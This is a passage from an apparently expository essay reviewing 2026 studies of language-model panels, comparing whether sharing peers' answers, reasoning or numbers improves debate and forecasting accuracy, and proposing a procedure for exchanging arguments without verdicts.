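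In another 487 cases, the copy switched to a peer's answer only when it could read the reasoning. Of these switches, 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another. On these figures alone, seeing the reasoning did slightly more harm than good.

But reasoning also prevented some errors. Among the cases that were stable in the control, the published rates imply 380 harmful adoptions in the full exchange, of which 166 were new. So at most 214 of the 295 errors from the verdict-only exchange recurred, and at least 81 did not. The rates also imply 445 corrections in the full exchange, with at least 50 of the 349 from the verdict-only exchange lost. Some of these reversals are probably due to chance, since a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Reasoning added a net 96 corrections and 85 errors.

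| | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Reconsideration control | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Verdict-only exchange | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full exchange | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Individual copies became more accurate with each addition, but their majority vote was no more accurate than when they reconsidered alone. Compared with the control, the full exchange corrected 107 majority answers and introduced errors in another 107. It also used 57 percent more tokens, the units of text that determine what a model costs to run.

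Dividing the cases by how many peers had given the same first answer as the copy helps explain why the vote did not improve. The next table covers the cases that were stable in the control. Its correction columns include only copies with at least one correct peer.

| Peers who agreed with the copy | Right to wrong, verdicts only | Right to wrong, full exchange | Wrong to right, verdicts only | Wrong to right, full exchange |
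|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.4% | 95.9% | 60.1% | 75.8% |
| 1 | 41.6% | 61.3% | 47.9% | 73.1% |
| 2 | 22.4% | 24.9% | 34.0% | 43.5% |
| 3 | 6.3% | 6.5% | 18.9% | 14.8% |

Reasoning had its largest effects on copies with little or no support. A copy that was right but alone almost always gave way after reading the others' arguments. In the bottom row, four copies share an answer and one dissents. When the dissenter was right, its bare answer corrected a member of the majority 18.9 percent of the time, but its answer with reasoning did so only 14.8 percent of the time. A panel that votes needs these corrections to overturn a wrong majority.

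Copies also often had no correct answer from a peer to adopt. Of the wrong answers that were stable in the control, 49.2 percent came from copies with no correct peer, and only 11.3 percent from copies facing a correct majority.

Hao and colleagues also tested panels of other models, which disagreed less often. Copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 questions and copies of Qwen3-Plus on 337. In both panels, sharing only verdicts produced almost as many errors as corrections (40 corrections and 39 errors for DeepSeek, 39 and 37 for Qwen). The experiments used a single round and panels of identical models, so a mixed panel might gain more. Every full exchange listed the peers' answers before their reasoning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

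### Reasons with the answer line removed

The message experiment in *Who Convinced Whom?* does include an arguments-only condition. Its panels consisted of three copies of a small model: Qwen3.5-9B, Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-4-E4B. Starting from cases in which a copy disagreed with at least one peer, the researchers prepared four versions of what the copy would read: the peers' full responses, only their final-answer lines, their responses without those lines, or nothing from peers. They then made the copy answer immediately and calculated

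m = log p(Y) − log p(X),

where X is the copy's earlier answer, Y is the peer's answer, and p is the probability the copy gives to each. If m rises by 1, the odds of Y against X are multiplied by about 2.7.

For Qwen, the answer line alone raised m by 0.59, which multiplies the odds by 1.8. The reasoning alone raised m by 1.31, which multiplies the odds by 3.7. Reasoning therefore accounted for 69 percent of the sum of the two effects, and for 66 percent on questions of knowledge and reasoning. For Gemma, reasoning's share was 60 percent across all questions.

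In Qwen, the separate effects of a peer's answer and argument added up almost exactly to the effect of the full response, so deleting the answer line removed only about a third of the peer's influence. In Llama, the full response moved m by 0.69 more than the sum of the two effects, which suggests that an answer and an argument reinforce each other. In Gemma, it moved m by 0.43 less than the sum, which suggests that they partly duplicate each other.

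These figures measure how strongly a peer pulled a copy toward its answer, not whether the answer was right, so they can't show whether sharing only arguments makes a panel more accurate. The researchers also removed only the final line. Many chains of reasoning state the conclusion earlier, and an argument that rules out every option but one still reveals the peer's choice. Some of the influence attributed to reasons therefore probably came from verdicts.

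Verdicts may matter more when there are more of them to count, which could explain why this result seems to conflict with experiments in which bare answers had most of the effect. Those experiments often used six peers who all gave the same answer, or one answer repeated six times, whereas here each copy read ordinary responses from two peers.

### One wrong answer, presented four ways

Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o adopts a wrong answer more often when the answer comes with a plausible argument. In each of 500 cases in their experiment, a single peer gave the wrong answer in one of four ways: by itself, with a statement that it was correct, with generic text, or with a plausible argument about the question.

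The generic text consisted of claims that would suit any question, such as that the option "fits the overall context". The plausible arguments mixed truth with error. One was about GARCH, a standard statistical model of market volatility. Its explanation that calm and turbulent periods tend to persist was correct, but the basic version of the model lacks the asymmetry it described. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong answer.

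| Wrong answer presented with | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Generic text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Generic text made GPT-4o more likely to accept the answer than a mere statement did, but it made DeepSeek less likely to. Plausible arguments raised acceptance above the level for generic text by 9 points for GPT-4o, 25 for DeepSeek and 18 for Qwen. They were about 100 tokens longer than the generic text, so length could explain some of that difference.

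The differences between rows are more informative than the percentages themselves, because some of the wrong answers GPT-4o seemed to adopt from the peer were ones it had already given. Each prompt stated that the model had first given the right answer, but GPT-4o had actually done so in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 others, its real first answer was the same wrong answer that the peer defended.

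Apparent evidence seems to matter more than skilful persuasion. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models that judge whether a proposed answer is correct. The judges were 12.7 percentage points less likely to reject a wrong answer when it came with an ordinary explanation, and 12.5 points less likely when the explanation was written to persuade. Of the wrong answers they labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, the judges accepted 36 to 39 percent when a plausible explanation was added, compared with 10 percent when the added text offered no support.

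*Who Flips?* (2026) likewise found no simple advantage for confident language. Models kept their answers more often when the wrong argument against them sounded more confident. They changed them more often when their first answer had been hesitant or long-winded. These are correlations, so they don't show that a confident tone makes an argument less persuasive.

The length of an argument can affect a model's decision, though the effect depends on the model and the question. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026), one model made a decision after reading answers and rationales from five peers, some of them instructed to defend a wrong answer. When only one peer had this instruction, lengthening its argument from a sentence to three paragraphs lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on BBQ, a test of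 social bias, by 3 to 4 points.

Some BBQ passages contain the answer to the question. For the rest, the correct response is that nobody can tell. Longer wrong arguments lowered the score of the larger Qwen2.5-14B by about 10 points when the passage contained the answer, but had little effect when it didn't.

Ko and colleagues then had three adversaries appeal to their own credibility, to logic or to emotion. None of these styles lowered the smaller model's accuracy further. Appeals to credibility and logic lowered the larger model's accuracy across the subjects of MMLU-Pro. On BBQ, all three styles lowered its accuracy, by up to 7 points, when the passage left the question open, but not when the passage contained the answer. Length had misled the same model on the opposite kind of question, so being a better reader doesn't protect a model against both. More capable adversaries also did more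 damage, even without instructions about style.

### Correct models that change their answers

The wrong arguments in those experiments were written to mislead, but models also persuade one another to give up correct answers when none is trying to mislead. Wynn and colleagues formed panels of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and let them exchange full responses for two rounds. Members changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and they were most likely to abandon a correct answer when no other member shared it. In the worst case, the majority-vote accuracy of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40 to 28 percent on MMLU.

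The losses in these panels show that an ordinary debate can do harm, but they could have come from the arguments, the answers that accompanied them or the request to answer again. The panels were not compared with models that reconsidered alone or with models that exchanged only verdicts.

Wynn and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful changes by telling members they would score one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong one. Members did not clearly abandon fewer correct answers, and in many cases they abandoned more. Hao and colleagues tried a more specific instruction in their verdict-only exchange, asking members to switch only if they could identify a concrete reason why their first answer was wrong. This made members less willing to switch, but no better at telling which peers were right. Among the fifth of cases in which members were most likely to follow a peer, harmful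 adoption fell by 1.4 points and beneficial adoption by 2.1, with no detectable change in accuracy.

### Rationales from the wrong problem

If peers' reasoning helps because of the information it gives about the problem, reasoning about a different problem should help less. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested this in *The Cost of Consensus* with teams of ten identical models over three rounds. In one condition, each model read its nine peers' answers and short rationales. In another, it read rationales for unrelated problems, and in a third, it revised its own answer alone. A vote then decided the team's answer.

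The problems came from GSM-Hard, which puts large and unusual numbers into school mathematics problems, and from difficult MMLU subjects such as college physics and formal logic. The table shows the percentage answered correctly.

| | One model, one attempt | Revising alone | Unrelated rationales | Peers' rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6 | 61.0 | 63.2 | 58.8 |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 24.7 | 48.3 | 31.3 | 20.7 |
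| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 19.7 | 41.0 | 40.3 | 39.3 |
| Hard MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3 | 66.7 | 65.0 | 60.7 |
| Hard MMLU, Ministral-3-8B | 53.7 | 65.3 | 65.3 | 62.0 |
| Hard MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.0 | 47.7 | 43.7 | 45.0 |

Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled between the first and last columns, but comparing only those columns would overstate the benefit of debate. Members did slightly better by revising alone, and better still with rationales for other problems. Peers' rationales did not beat revising alone in any row, although Llama's differences are small enough to be chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens.

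The advantage of unrelated rationales doesn't mean that relevance itself was harmful. The unrelated rationales were coherent reasoning, and Bertalanič and Fortuna point out that members could have learned useful arithmetic steps or a clearer format from them. They also contained no wrong answer to the problem at hand that members could copy.

The test also put peer reasoning at a disadvantage by limiting each rationale to about 140 tokens. An argument cut off partway may lose the step a reader needs to check, while the answer given with it remains complete.

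Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard deserves particular caution because some of the lost answers may have been incomplete responses rather than changed answers. Its members lost a correct answer 70 percent of the time there, but only 14.8 percent of the time on the MMLU questions. In pilot runs on MMLU, a limit of 350 tokens per response had left many answers in an unusable format, especially Ministral's, so the limit was raised to 1,024. It stayed at 350 on GSM-Hard, where debate also made Ministral's responses longer.

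Members of the Qwen team seemed to gain from their peers on GSM-Hard, where they corrected 18.8 percent of their wrong answers and abandoned 6.9 percent of their right ones. The team as a whole did not benefit, which Bertalanič and Fortuna blame on the vote. A simpler explanation is that members working alone also correct their mistakes, so corrections made during a debate may not be due to it.

Peers' rationales increased agreement in the Qwen and Llama teams but not in the Ministral teams. On GSM-Hard, the share of Qwen's members who gave the team's most common answer was 83.5 percent after debate, compared with 73.0 percent after revising alone. For Ministral, the shares were 42.3 and 55.2 percent. *Who Convinced Whom?* shows that greater agreement can be a problem because panels may agree on a wrong answer. Debate made the majority about one point more accurate than the initial vote for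 Qwen and Gemma, with a smaller and uncertain gain for Llama. But panels of all three models were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone. Panels that moved from a two-to-one split to unanimity chose the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 percent of the time.

### Disagreement without a change of answer

On questions of opinion, newer models may argue at length and hardly change their positions. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) gave 50 questions from international opinion surveys to committees of two or three models. The members included several versions of GPT-5.6, Qwen3.8-27B and a model called Inkling. Before each reply, Qian told the member to seek common ground, told it to stress-test the other position, or gave no instruction about tone.

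The tone instruction greatly changed how much members agreed in their replies. Depending on the committee, 70.7 to 96.3 percent of replies expressed strong agreement under the friendly instruction, compared with 9.5 to 19.3 percent under the hostile one. Yet members ended with their initial choice in 92.2 to 96.6 percent of comparisons.

In one exchange, GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed with the claim that university matters more for boys than for girls. Under the hostile instruction, Terra objected to two of Inkling's reasons, one of them being that university education is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation but kept its answer.

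Qian also measured how strongly members supported their own earlier statements. In one test, a member rated its statement after reading either a peer's objection or filler text of similar length. When the two sides disagreed mildly, the objection lowered Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases. Inkling's rating rarely moved. Peers' reasoning can therefore change how strongly a model supports its position, even if its final answer stays the same.

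The stable answers don't show that members can resist bad arguments. These questions have no correct answers, so keeping a position could be sensible or stubborn. Members also agreed strongly with most messages even without an instruction about tone, so they often had little reason to switch. Still, the result suggests that a lively dispute in a debate transcript may be mostly a product of the prompt.

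### When a reader can check an argument

In Hao and colleagues' results for GPT-4o on MMLU-Pro, adding peers' reasoning led copies of the model to accept more corrections but also more errors. After adjustment for how many peers agreed with each copy, beneficial adoption rose from 33.1 to 40.4 percent and harmful adoption from 24.4 to 32.1 percent. This favours the view that reasoning mainly makes claims more convincing, because models that used it to check claims should accept fewer errors. Reasoning did prevent some errors, which suggests that some checking took place, but not enough to outweigh its persuasive effect.

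The timing of changes also suggests limited checking. *Who Convinced Whom?* examined cases in which a member later changed its answer, and made the member choose before it had written any reasoning. In debate, this early choice already matched the eventual answer 65.4 percent of the time for Qwen, 52.4 percent for Llama and 48.5 percent for Gemma, compared with 22.3, 35.4 and 12.6 percent when members reconsidered alone. A model might do some checking while it reads, but in about half or more of the changes in debate, the reasoning it wrote afterwards did not lead it to the new answer.

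The effect of debate varied with the kind of question. In Wynn and colleagues' panels, debate improved the majority vote in six of ten groupings on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in three of ten on MMLU, and in none on common-sense questions. Many of the changes were small, but this order is what we would expect if arguments help more when a reader can verify them. A reader can check a mathematical argument by redoing the calculation. One of the common-sense questions asked what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and the options included "wearing out" and "falling apart". A model could argue fluently for either, and no calculation would show which one the test's writers intended.

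GSM-Hard problems use large numbers that make the arithmetic itself difficult. Although the problems are checkable in principle, a model that can't do the calculation can't check a peer's version of it either. Giving the models a calculator or another way to test claims could reduce this difficulty.

Directing members to particular claims may help too. Bao and colleagues extended standard debate by letting members comment on a peer's reasoning to support, rebut, refine or question it. With Qwen3-30B, this raised individual members' accuracy by an average of 3.62 points across competition mathematics, graduate-level science and a test of common misconceptions. The average doesn't show which kind of question benefited most.

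These findings suggest that withholding verdicts is more promising for problems the models can check themselves, because they receive arguments to verify without an answer they might copy. On common-sense questions and disputed facts, a persuasive wrong argument could still mislead them even without its final answer, and they would no longer see which peers had reached a different answer.

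## Panels that forecast and estimate

Withholding verdicts is hardest to justify when the verdict is a number. If a model gives three good reasons to expect more unemployment claims, the reasons don't show whether it puts the chance at 60 percent or 90. Words are a poor replacement for the number, since "likely" could mean either.

Numbers are also easy to average without any exchange, so an exchange has to beat a strong alternative. If k estimates have errors with standard deviation σ, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of their average has standard deviation

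σ√((1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k).

As an invented example, suppose three forecasters each have a standard error of 15 points, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The average of their forecasts has an error of about 10.2 points. If an exchange cuts each forecaster's error to 12.5 points but raises the correlation to 0.8, the panel becomes less accurate, because the error of the average rises to about 11.6 points.

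The usual argument for hiding numbers is that they act as anchors. The strength of that argument depends on how seeing a number affects a language model and on whether the number is accurate.

### A number in the prompt

Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, gave six open models high and low anchors and measured how the probabilities of their possible answers shifted. Most shifts were toward the anchor, but their size varied widely between models. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) summarizes experiments by Owusu and Feldman in which models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, while unsure models remained susceptible even when they were accurate. This pattern is bad for a panel because human groups that exchange only numbers can improve when the better-informed people move less, whereas here the accurate but unsure members would move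 more.

Anchoring experiments often use numbers that carry no information, however, while a forecast from a competent source carries some and can improve a model's own forecast. ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, takes half its questions from prediction markets and other forecasting sites. Its organizers run their baseline models on these questions twice, once with the site's current price or crowd forecast in the prompt and once without. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compares the two sets of runs on an index where always forecasting 50 percent scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. The median score was 51.5 without the price or crowd forecast and 68.1 with it, and including it helped in 29 of 30 runs.

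A forecaster that copied the market price would have scored 70.9. So the models gained a lot from seeing the price, and on balance they lost accuracy when they departed from it. Hiding the price to prevent anchoring would have been a mistake. But a market price combines the bets of many people, some of them well informed, and these baseline models could not look up recent news. A panel member's forecast is usually less useful to see, because it comes from a single model with much the same information as the model reading it.

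### Forecasts shared with their reasons

Schneider and Schramm ran full exchanges in four kinds of panel on their 202 questions. The table shows the log loss of each panel's median forecast.

| Panel | Before exchange | After exchange | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models, same information | 0.501 | 0.481 | −0.020 | 0.017 |
| Three different models, divided information | 0.475 | 0.453 | −0.022 | 0.18 |
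| Three copies of one model, same information | 0.525 | 0.545 | +0.020 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model, divided information | 0.517 | 0.525 | +0.008 | 0.72 |

Mixed panels whose models all had the same information improved by about 4 percent, and their Brier score fell from 0.162 to 0.153. The gain is small and the evidence for it is moderate. Schneider and Schramm ran four such tests without correcting for multiple tests, and the simplest correction would require a p-value below 0.0125. The gain was about the same size when each model had different information, but it varied twice as much from question to question, so that gain could easily be due to chance.

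Dividing the information was meant to test whether panels benefit from pooling what they know, but the information was not useful enough for the test to work. Models that received all of it did not forecast detectably better on their own than models that received none. Schneider and Schramm had extracted the information from forecasters' comments on the website Metaculus, and they suggest that compressing the comments may have removed the useful detail.

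The experiment had no reconsideration control, but the panels of identical models partly serve as one. They also had a second chance to think and didn't improve, so a second attempt alone probably doesn't explain the gain in mixed panels. The models in mixed panels may have learned from arguments they hadn't considered, or the weaker forecasters may have moved toward the stronger ones' numbers, since a full exchange allows both.

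### Counting disks in a jar

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) comes closest to testing numbers against conversation. It adapts a small-group design that Navajas had earlier used with a live audience. Three small models, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, estimated the number of plastic disks in a glass jar from 14 photographs. The true counts ranged from 38 to 589. Each model made 12 separate estimates per photograph, which gave 12 groups of three.

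The groups then took one of two routes:

- In the numbers-only condition, each model saw the other two models' first estimates and gave a new one.
- In the conversation, the models exchanged messages of about seven words for up to ten rounds, until all three declared the same number.

Seeing numbers made the estimates more accurate, and conversation made them more accurate still. The two improvements were about equally large, each with an effect size of 0.24, which researchers conventionally call small. (Some of the paper's p-values are as low as 10⁻⁸³, but those compare thousands of resampled averages and say little about how large or reliable the effect is.)

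Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues measured error as the squared difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the true count. Conversation lowered this error from 0.195 for the average of a group's first estimates to 0.164 for the number the group agreed on, so the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 2.8. Individual error fell from 0.230 in the models' first estimates to 0.159 in the final private estimates they gave after the conversation.

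This result shows that a conversation containing numbers can do better than a single look at numbers. We can't tell from it whether the conversation would have worked as well without numbers, so it doesn't establish that reasons work better than numbers. The models began the conversation without seeing each other's first estimates, but they had to agree on a number in very short messages, so they told each other numbers throughout. They also had up to ten turns, while the numbers-only group had one revision.

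Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking, just as in Schneider and Schramm's experiment. Gemini's estimates, averaged without any conversation, were more accurate than the numbers the mixed groups agreed on. Some of the mixed groups' gain could therefore have come from the other two models moving their estimates toward Gemini's.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues found similar gains on other tasks. When the models rated 100 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, a group's agreed rating predicted the conference's decisions slightly better than the average of its members' first ratings. On the 2026 football World Cup, the combined group forecasts beat the average of independent forecasts in 31 of 44 events. The group forecasts were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from prices on Polymarket, a betting market, although the models had no access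 to recent news. The independent average was only slightly less accurate than the market, which again shows how much averaging alone improves forecasts.

The best single model beat the mixed groups on both tasks, but a different model was best on each. Claude was best at rating papers, where Gemini was worst, and Gemini was best on the World Cup task. A mixed group is a reasonable choice for someone who doesn't know in advance which model to trust.

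The private answers after a conversation may also be less independent than they look. In the paper-rating study, they exactly matched the group's number for 82 of the 100 papers. In another study, where the models rated how suspicious an AI agent's behavior was, 417 of 447 private ratings matched the group's. Averaging such answers mostly counts the group's verdict three times.

### Rationales without probabilities

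InfoDelphi, a forecasting system from Carnegie Mellon University, comes much closer to an arguments-only exchange. Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, designed it around the idea that panel members should have different evidence to discuss. In the version published in July, agents saw their peers' rationales, probabilities and yes-or-no predictions. In the December version, they see rationales and the labels of cited documents, without probabilities, predictions or a panel average.

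The December version works as follows, by default with three copies of one model:

1. A program ranks up to 20 documents by how well their words match the question. The top half goes to every agent, and the program deals out the rest so that each remaining document goes to one agent only.
2. Each agent writes a probability and a rationale that cites its documents.
3. The agents read one another's rationales. If a rationale cites a private document, the system adds the full document to everyone's evidence.
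4. Each agent gives a new probability, and the system averages them.
5. The system moves the average toward 30 percent, because the model tends to be too ready to say yes. It multiplies the distance from 30 by 0.8 for averages below 30 percent and by 0.5 for averages above it, so 94 percent becomes 62.

One question was whether the singer Sabrina Carpenter would say the word "nervous" during a television appearance. Two agents had seen an interview in which she used the word, and they forecast 68 and 72 percent. The third agent forecast 22 percent, because a particular word rarely comes up in any one broadcast. After reading the rationales, the agents moved to 28, 24 and 23 percent. Carpenter did not say the word. In a standard debate on the same question, where every agent had all the documents and saw the others' predictions, the panel ended at 68 percent.

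The third agent's numbers were hidden, but it wrote in its rationale that the starting probability was "well below 0.5". This base rate is a legitimate reason, but the question had so little other evidence that stating it almost revealed the agent's verdict. Designers have to expect forecasting rationales to reveal at least which side of 50 percent each agent is on.

Agents that can't see each other's numbers may also be unsure how far to move their own. On a question about whether Elon Musk would post at least 500 times in a week, one agent misread a statistic and forecast 62 percent, then lowered its forecast to 18 percent because of its peers' arguments. But another agent, which had correctly started at 8 percent, raised its forecast to 31 percent after reading the exchange. The panel's average still improved, from 27 to 22 percent.

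### Where InfoDelphi's gains come from

Li and colleagues tested the December version on 250 Polymarket questions, a set they call PolyGym, and on 231 questions from another benchmark, FutureX. The best competing method on both sets was a standard debate in which all agents had the same evidence. InfoDelphi's Brier score was 13 percent lower than the debate's on PolyGym and 18 percent lower on FutureX.

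Those percentages compare InfoDelphi after the adjustment toward 30 percent with a debate without it. InfoDelphi leads by about 9 percent on both sets when neither method is adjusted, but by 4.5 percent on PolyGym and 2.8 percent on FutureX when both are, and neither of those smaller leads is statistically significant. Li and colleagues report these comparisons themselves and credit the combination of divided evidence and adjustment.

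The adjustment has a large effect because most of the questions resolved as "no". On PolyGym only 58 of the 250 events happened, so a forecaster who said 23 percent every time would have had a Brier score of 0.178, slightly better than the standard debate's 0.1815. Almost any change that made the agents less likely to predict "yes" would have helped.

The main comparison in the December version is meant to show how much dividing the evidence contributes, but it changes two things at once, because members of the panel with undivided evidence also see one another's numbers. A further condition separates the two changes by giving everyone all the evidence while keeping the numbers hidden. The table gives Brier scores before any adjustment.

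| | PolyGym | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Same evidence, probabilities and rationales shared | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| Same evidence, only rationales shared | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Divided evidence, only rationales shared | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

On PolyGym, nearly all of the gain comes from hiding the numbers, and dividing the evidence adds nothing. The reverse is true on FutureX, so the paper's emphasis on divided evidence fits only one of its two datasets. The first two rows matter most for choosing between a full exchange and an arguments-only exchange, and they show one clear improvement and one tie.

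That result gives some support for withholding verdicts, but it is not conclusive. The panels that shared only rationales also shared longer ones, so they differed in more than whether they shared numbers. Cautious forecasts also score well on PolyGym, so sharing rationales may have done better there partly because it spread arguments about low base rates.

The July version kept numbers visible by default and used 375 questions, so its scores aren't comparable with the later ones. But it does include a verdict-only exchange.

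| July version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided evidence, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Divided evidence, only numbers and predictions shared | 0.211 |
| Divided evidence, numbers and rationales shared | 0.178 |
| Same evidence, numbers and rationales shared | 0.193 |

In InfoDelphi, sharing only numbers was no better than not communicating. Numbers alone did help in the jar study. The difference makes sense because the jar groups contained models of unequal skill looking at the same photograph, so a model could see from the others' numbers that its own was far out of line. InfoDelphi's agents were copies of one model with different documents, and they couldn't learn what was in each other's documents from a probability. A third round of discussion made the July panels worse (0.196).

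Li and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for dividing evidence. In their model, each document contributes an independent error, and an agent's error is the average over the documents it reads. If three agents read the same documents, they make the same error, and averaging their forecasts doesn't reduce it. With InfoDelphi's default split, a quarter of each agent's documents are private, which in this model makes the variance of the panel's error 17 percent lower than if all the documents were shared.

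This comparison assumes that each agent reads the same number of documents either way. In the experiments, agents with undivided evidence read about 20 documents and agents with divided evidence about 13. Under the model's assumptions, the variance before any exchange is then 25 percent higher with divided evidence. The exchange has to make up for this, so it matters that the system passes on the full text of cited documents. Dividing the evidence is easier to justify when there is too much for one agent to read. It also has a practical benefit here, since InfoDelphi processed about 20 percent less input text than the standard debate.

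### Estimates of risk

Some panels estimate quantities that nobody will ever observe, such as the probability that a certain kind of attacker could break into a hospital's computers. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) ran the Delphi method with five copies of a model playing different experts and another model as the mediator. The mediator sends back both summary statistics and the main arguments, without names.

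To check the estimates against known answers, Lorenz and Fritz asked panels to predict how often an AI agent succeeded on a set of cybersecurity tasks, given the success rates of other agents. This part of the study used a single round without feedback. In one condition the panel saw the values without the names of the agents and tasks, and in another it saw the same values with full descriptions. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual success rates.

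| Benchmark | Bare values | Full descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Cybench | −0.22 | 0.97 |
| CyberGym | −0.40 | 0.92 |

Even a sensible guess would produce these negative correlations, so they are less alarming than they look. Suppose three agents have success rates of 10, 20 and 60 percent. A panel that sees only anonymous numbers can do little else but predict each agent's rate by averaging the other two. It would predict 40 percent for the weakest agent and 15 percent for the strongest.

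Most of the improvement came from the agents' names, which let the models use what they already knew about each agent's abilities. The values in this test were evidence rather than peers' verdicts, so the test did not directly measure the effect of hiding verdicts. It does show that a number is much more useful to a reader who knows what it refers to, which also applies to figures that panel members cite in their arguments.

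A number can mislead even when it is described, if its role is unclear. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware study, the briefing gave 30 percent as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as the amount they pay. The panels had to estimate the payment from a victim who pays, but four of the five experts in each panel started from 30 percent of $550,000, or $165,000. When Lorenz and Fritz stated the question more explicitly, the estimates moved much closer to those of human experts. The error came from the ambiguous question, so no rule about hiding verdicts would have prevented it.

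The full exchanges in *Scalable Delphi* show that members of one panel converge quickly. In the ransomware study, experts played by the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average before the mediator's feedback and by 0.5 afterwards. Estimates from different models, which ran in separate panels, still differed by 4.4 points. Lorenz and Fritz therefore recommend judging uncertainty by the spread of the first answers and by the disagreement between models, as the Zurich experiments with people also suggest. Both the models and the human experts moved toward the panel's average, but the models' rationales mentioned it more often.

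### How AI forecasters compare with people

In summer 2026, a team of the ten best AI bots forecast about as well as a team of ten professional forecasters in a comparison that Metaculus runs regularly. Papers from 2025 often describe AI systems as clearly worse than skilled human forecasters, and Schneider and Schramm cite a tournament that people won by a wide margin, but that description is now out of date. According to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the bots trailed by 20.03 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, the tournament from which Schneider and Schramm took their questions. They trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer 2026, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). Four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot.

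Other comparisons have produced similar results. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy, though the human forecasts dated from 2024. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot led the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, and AI agents held five of the top ten places. Market prices are still harder to beat. Dominus tested 527 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench and, after correcting for the number of tests, found none demonstrably better than the market price the forecaster had been shown, and 442 worse.

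These advances limit what a designer can learn from the panel experiments today. Schneider and Schramm used models from the period when bots were far behind, and the jar study deliberately used small, cheap models. Stronger forecasters may have fewer mistakes for their peers to correct, or they may be better at using a peer's argument, and neither experiment shows which. The choice of members also matters a great deal. Wilson found that in summer 2026 a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the team of ten.

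## How to run an exchange of arguments without verdicts

Withholding verdicts takes more than deleting the last line of each response. Models also state verdicts in words, repeat one another's evidence so that it works like a vote, and give reasons from which a reader can infer the answer. A procedure that deals with all of this has seven steps:

1. Each model records a private first answer, which the program seals.
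2. Each model writes its evidence and inferences as separate claims.
3. The program removes every concluding answer, number and statement of confidence.
4. It removes names and tallies.
5. It merges duplicate claims.
6. Each model reads the merged list and privately gives a revised answer.
7. A fixed rule combines the sealed and revised answers.

The December version of InfoDelphi comes close to this, but it passes on whole rationales instead of a merged list, and it averages only the final forecasts. Researchers have tested several other steps one at a time, mostly in debates where every answer stayed visible.

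As an illustration, suppose it is April 1 and four models, A to D, have to forecast whether a city's new tram line will open by June 30. (The question, the messages and all the figures in this example are invented.)

### Sealing the first answers

The four models' first forecasts are 80, 75, 70 and 25 percent. The program stores them where no later prompt can change them and doesn't show any model the others' forecasts. This adds almost no work, because nearly every panel already collects first answers.

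A sealed answer preserves a view that a model may later stop expressing. In *Silent Dissent*, agents answered questions that depend on an unstated intermediate fact, such as the capital of the country where sushi originated (the intermediate fact is Japan). They then faced a majority with a different answer. In three of the four models, agents that switched to the majority's answer still represented their original intermediate fact internally. Artificially adding that representation restored the original answer in the two Qwen models, but not in Gemma. A change of answer therefore doesn't prove that an argument persuaded the model, and a count of final answers can overstate how much the panel agrees.

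The designer also has to decide whether to show each model its own first answer when it revises. Seeing it gives the model a position to defend, so a bad argument is less likely to change a right answer, but the model is also less likely to correct a mistake when the argument is good. Leaving it out makes more sense when each model began with only part of the evidence, because first answers are least reliable then.

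### Writing separate claims

Each claim should contain one fact or one inference, name its source, and make sense by itself. "Test runs will start on April 14, according to the operator" is one claim, and "Ninety days of test runs starting on April 14 would end on July 13" is another. One prompt can collect both the claims and the model's initial answer, with the answer in its own field after the claims. A model that writes its answer first, such as "80 percent", may then list only claims that support it.

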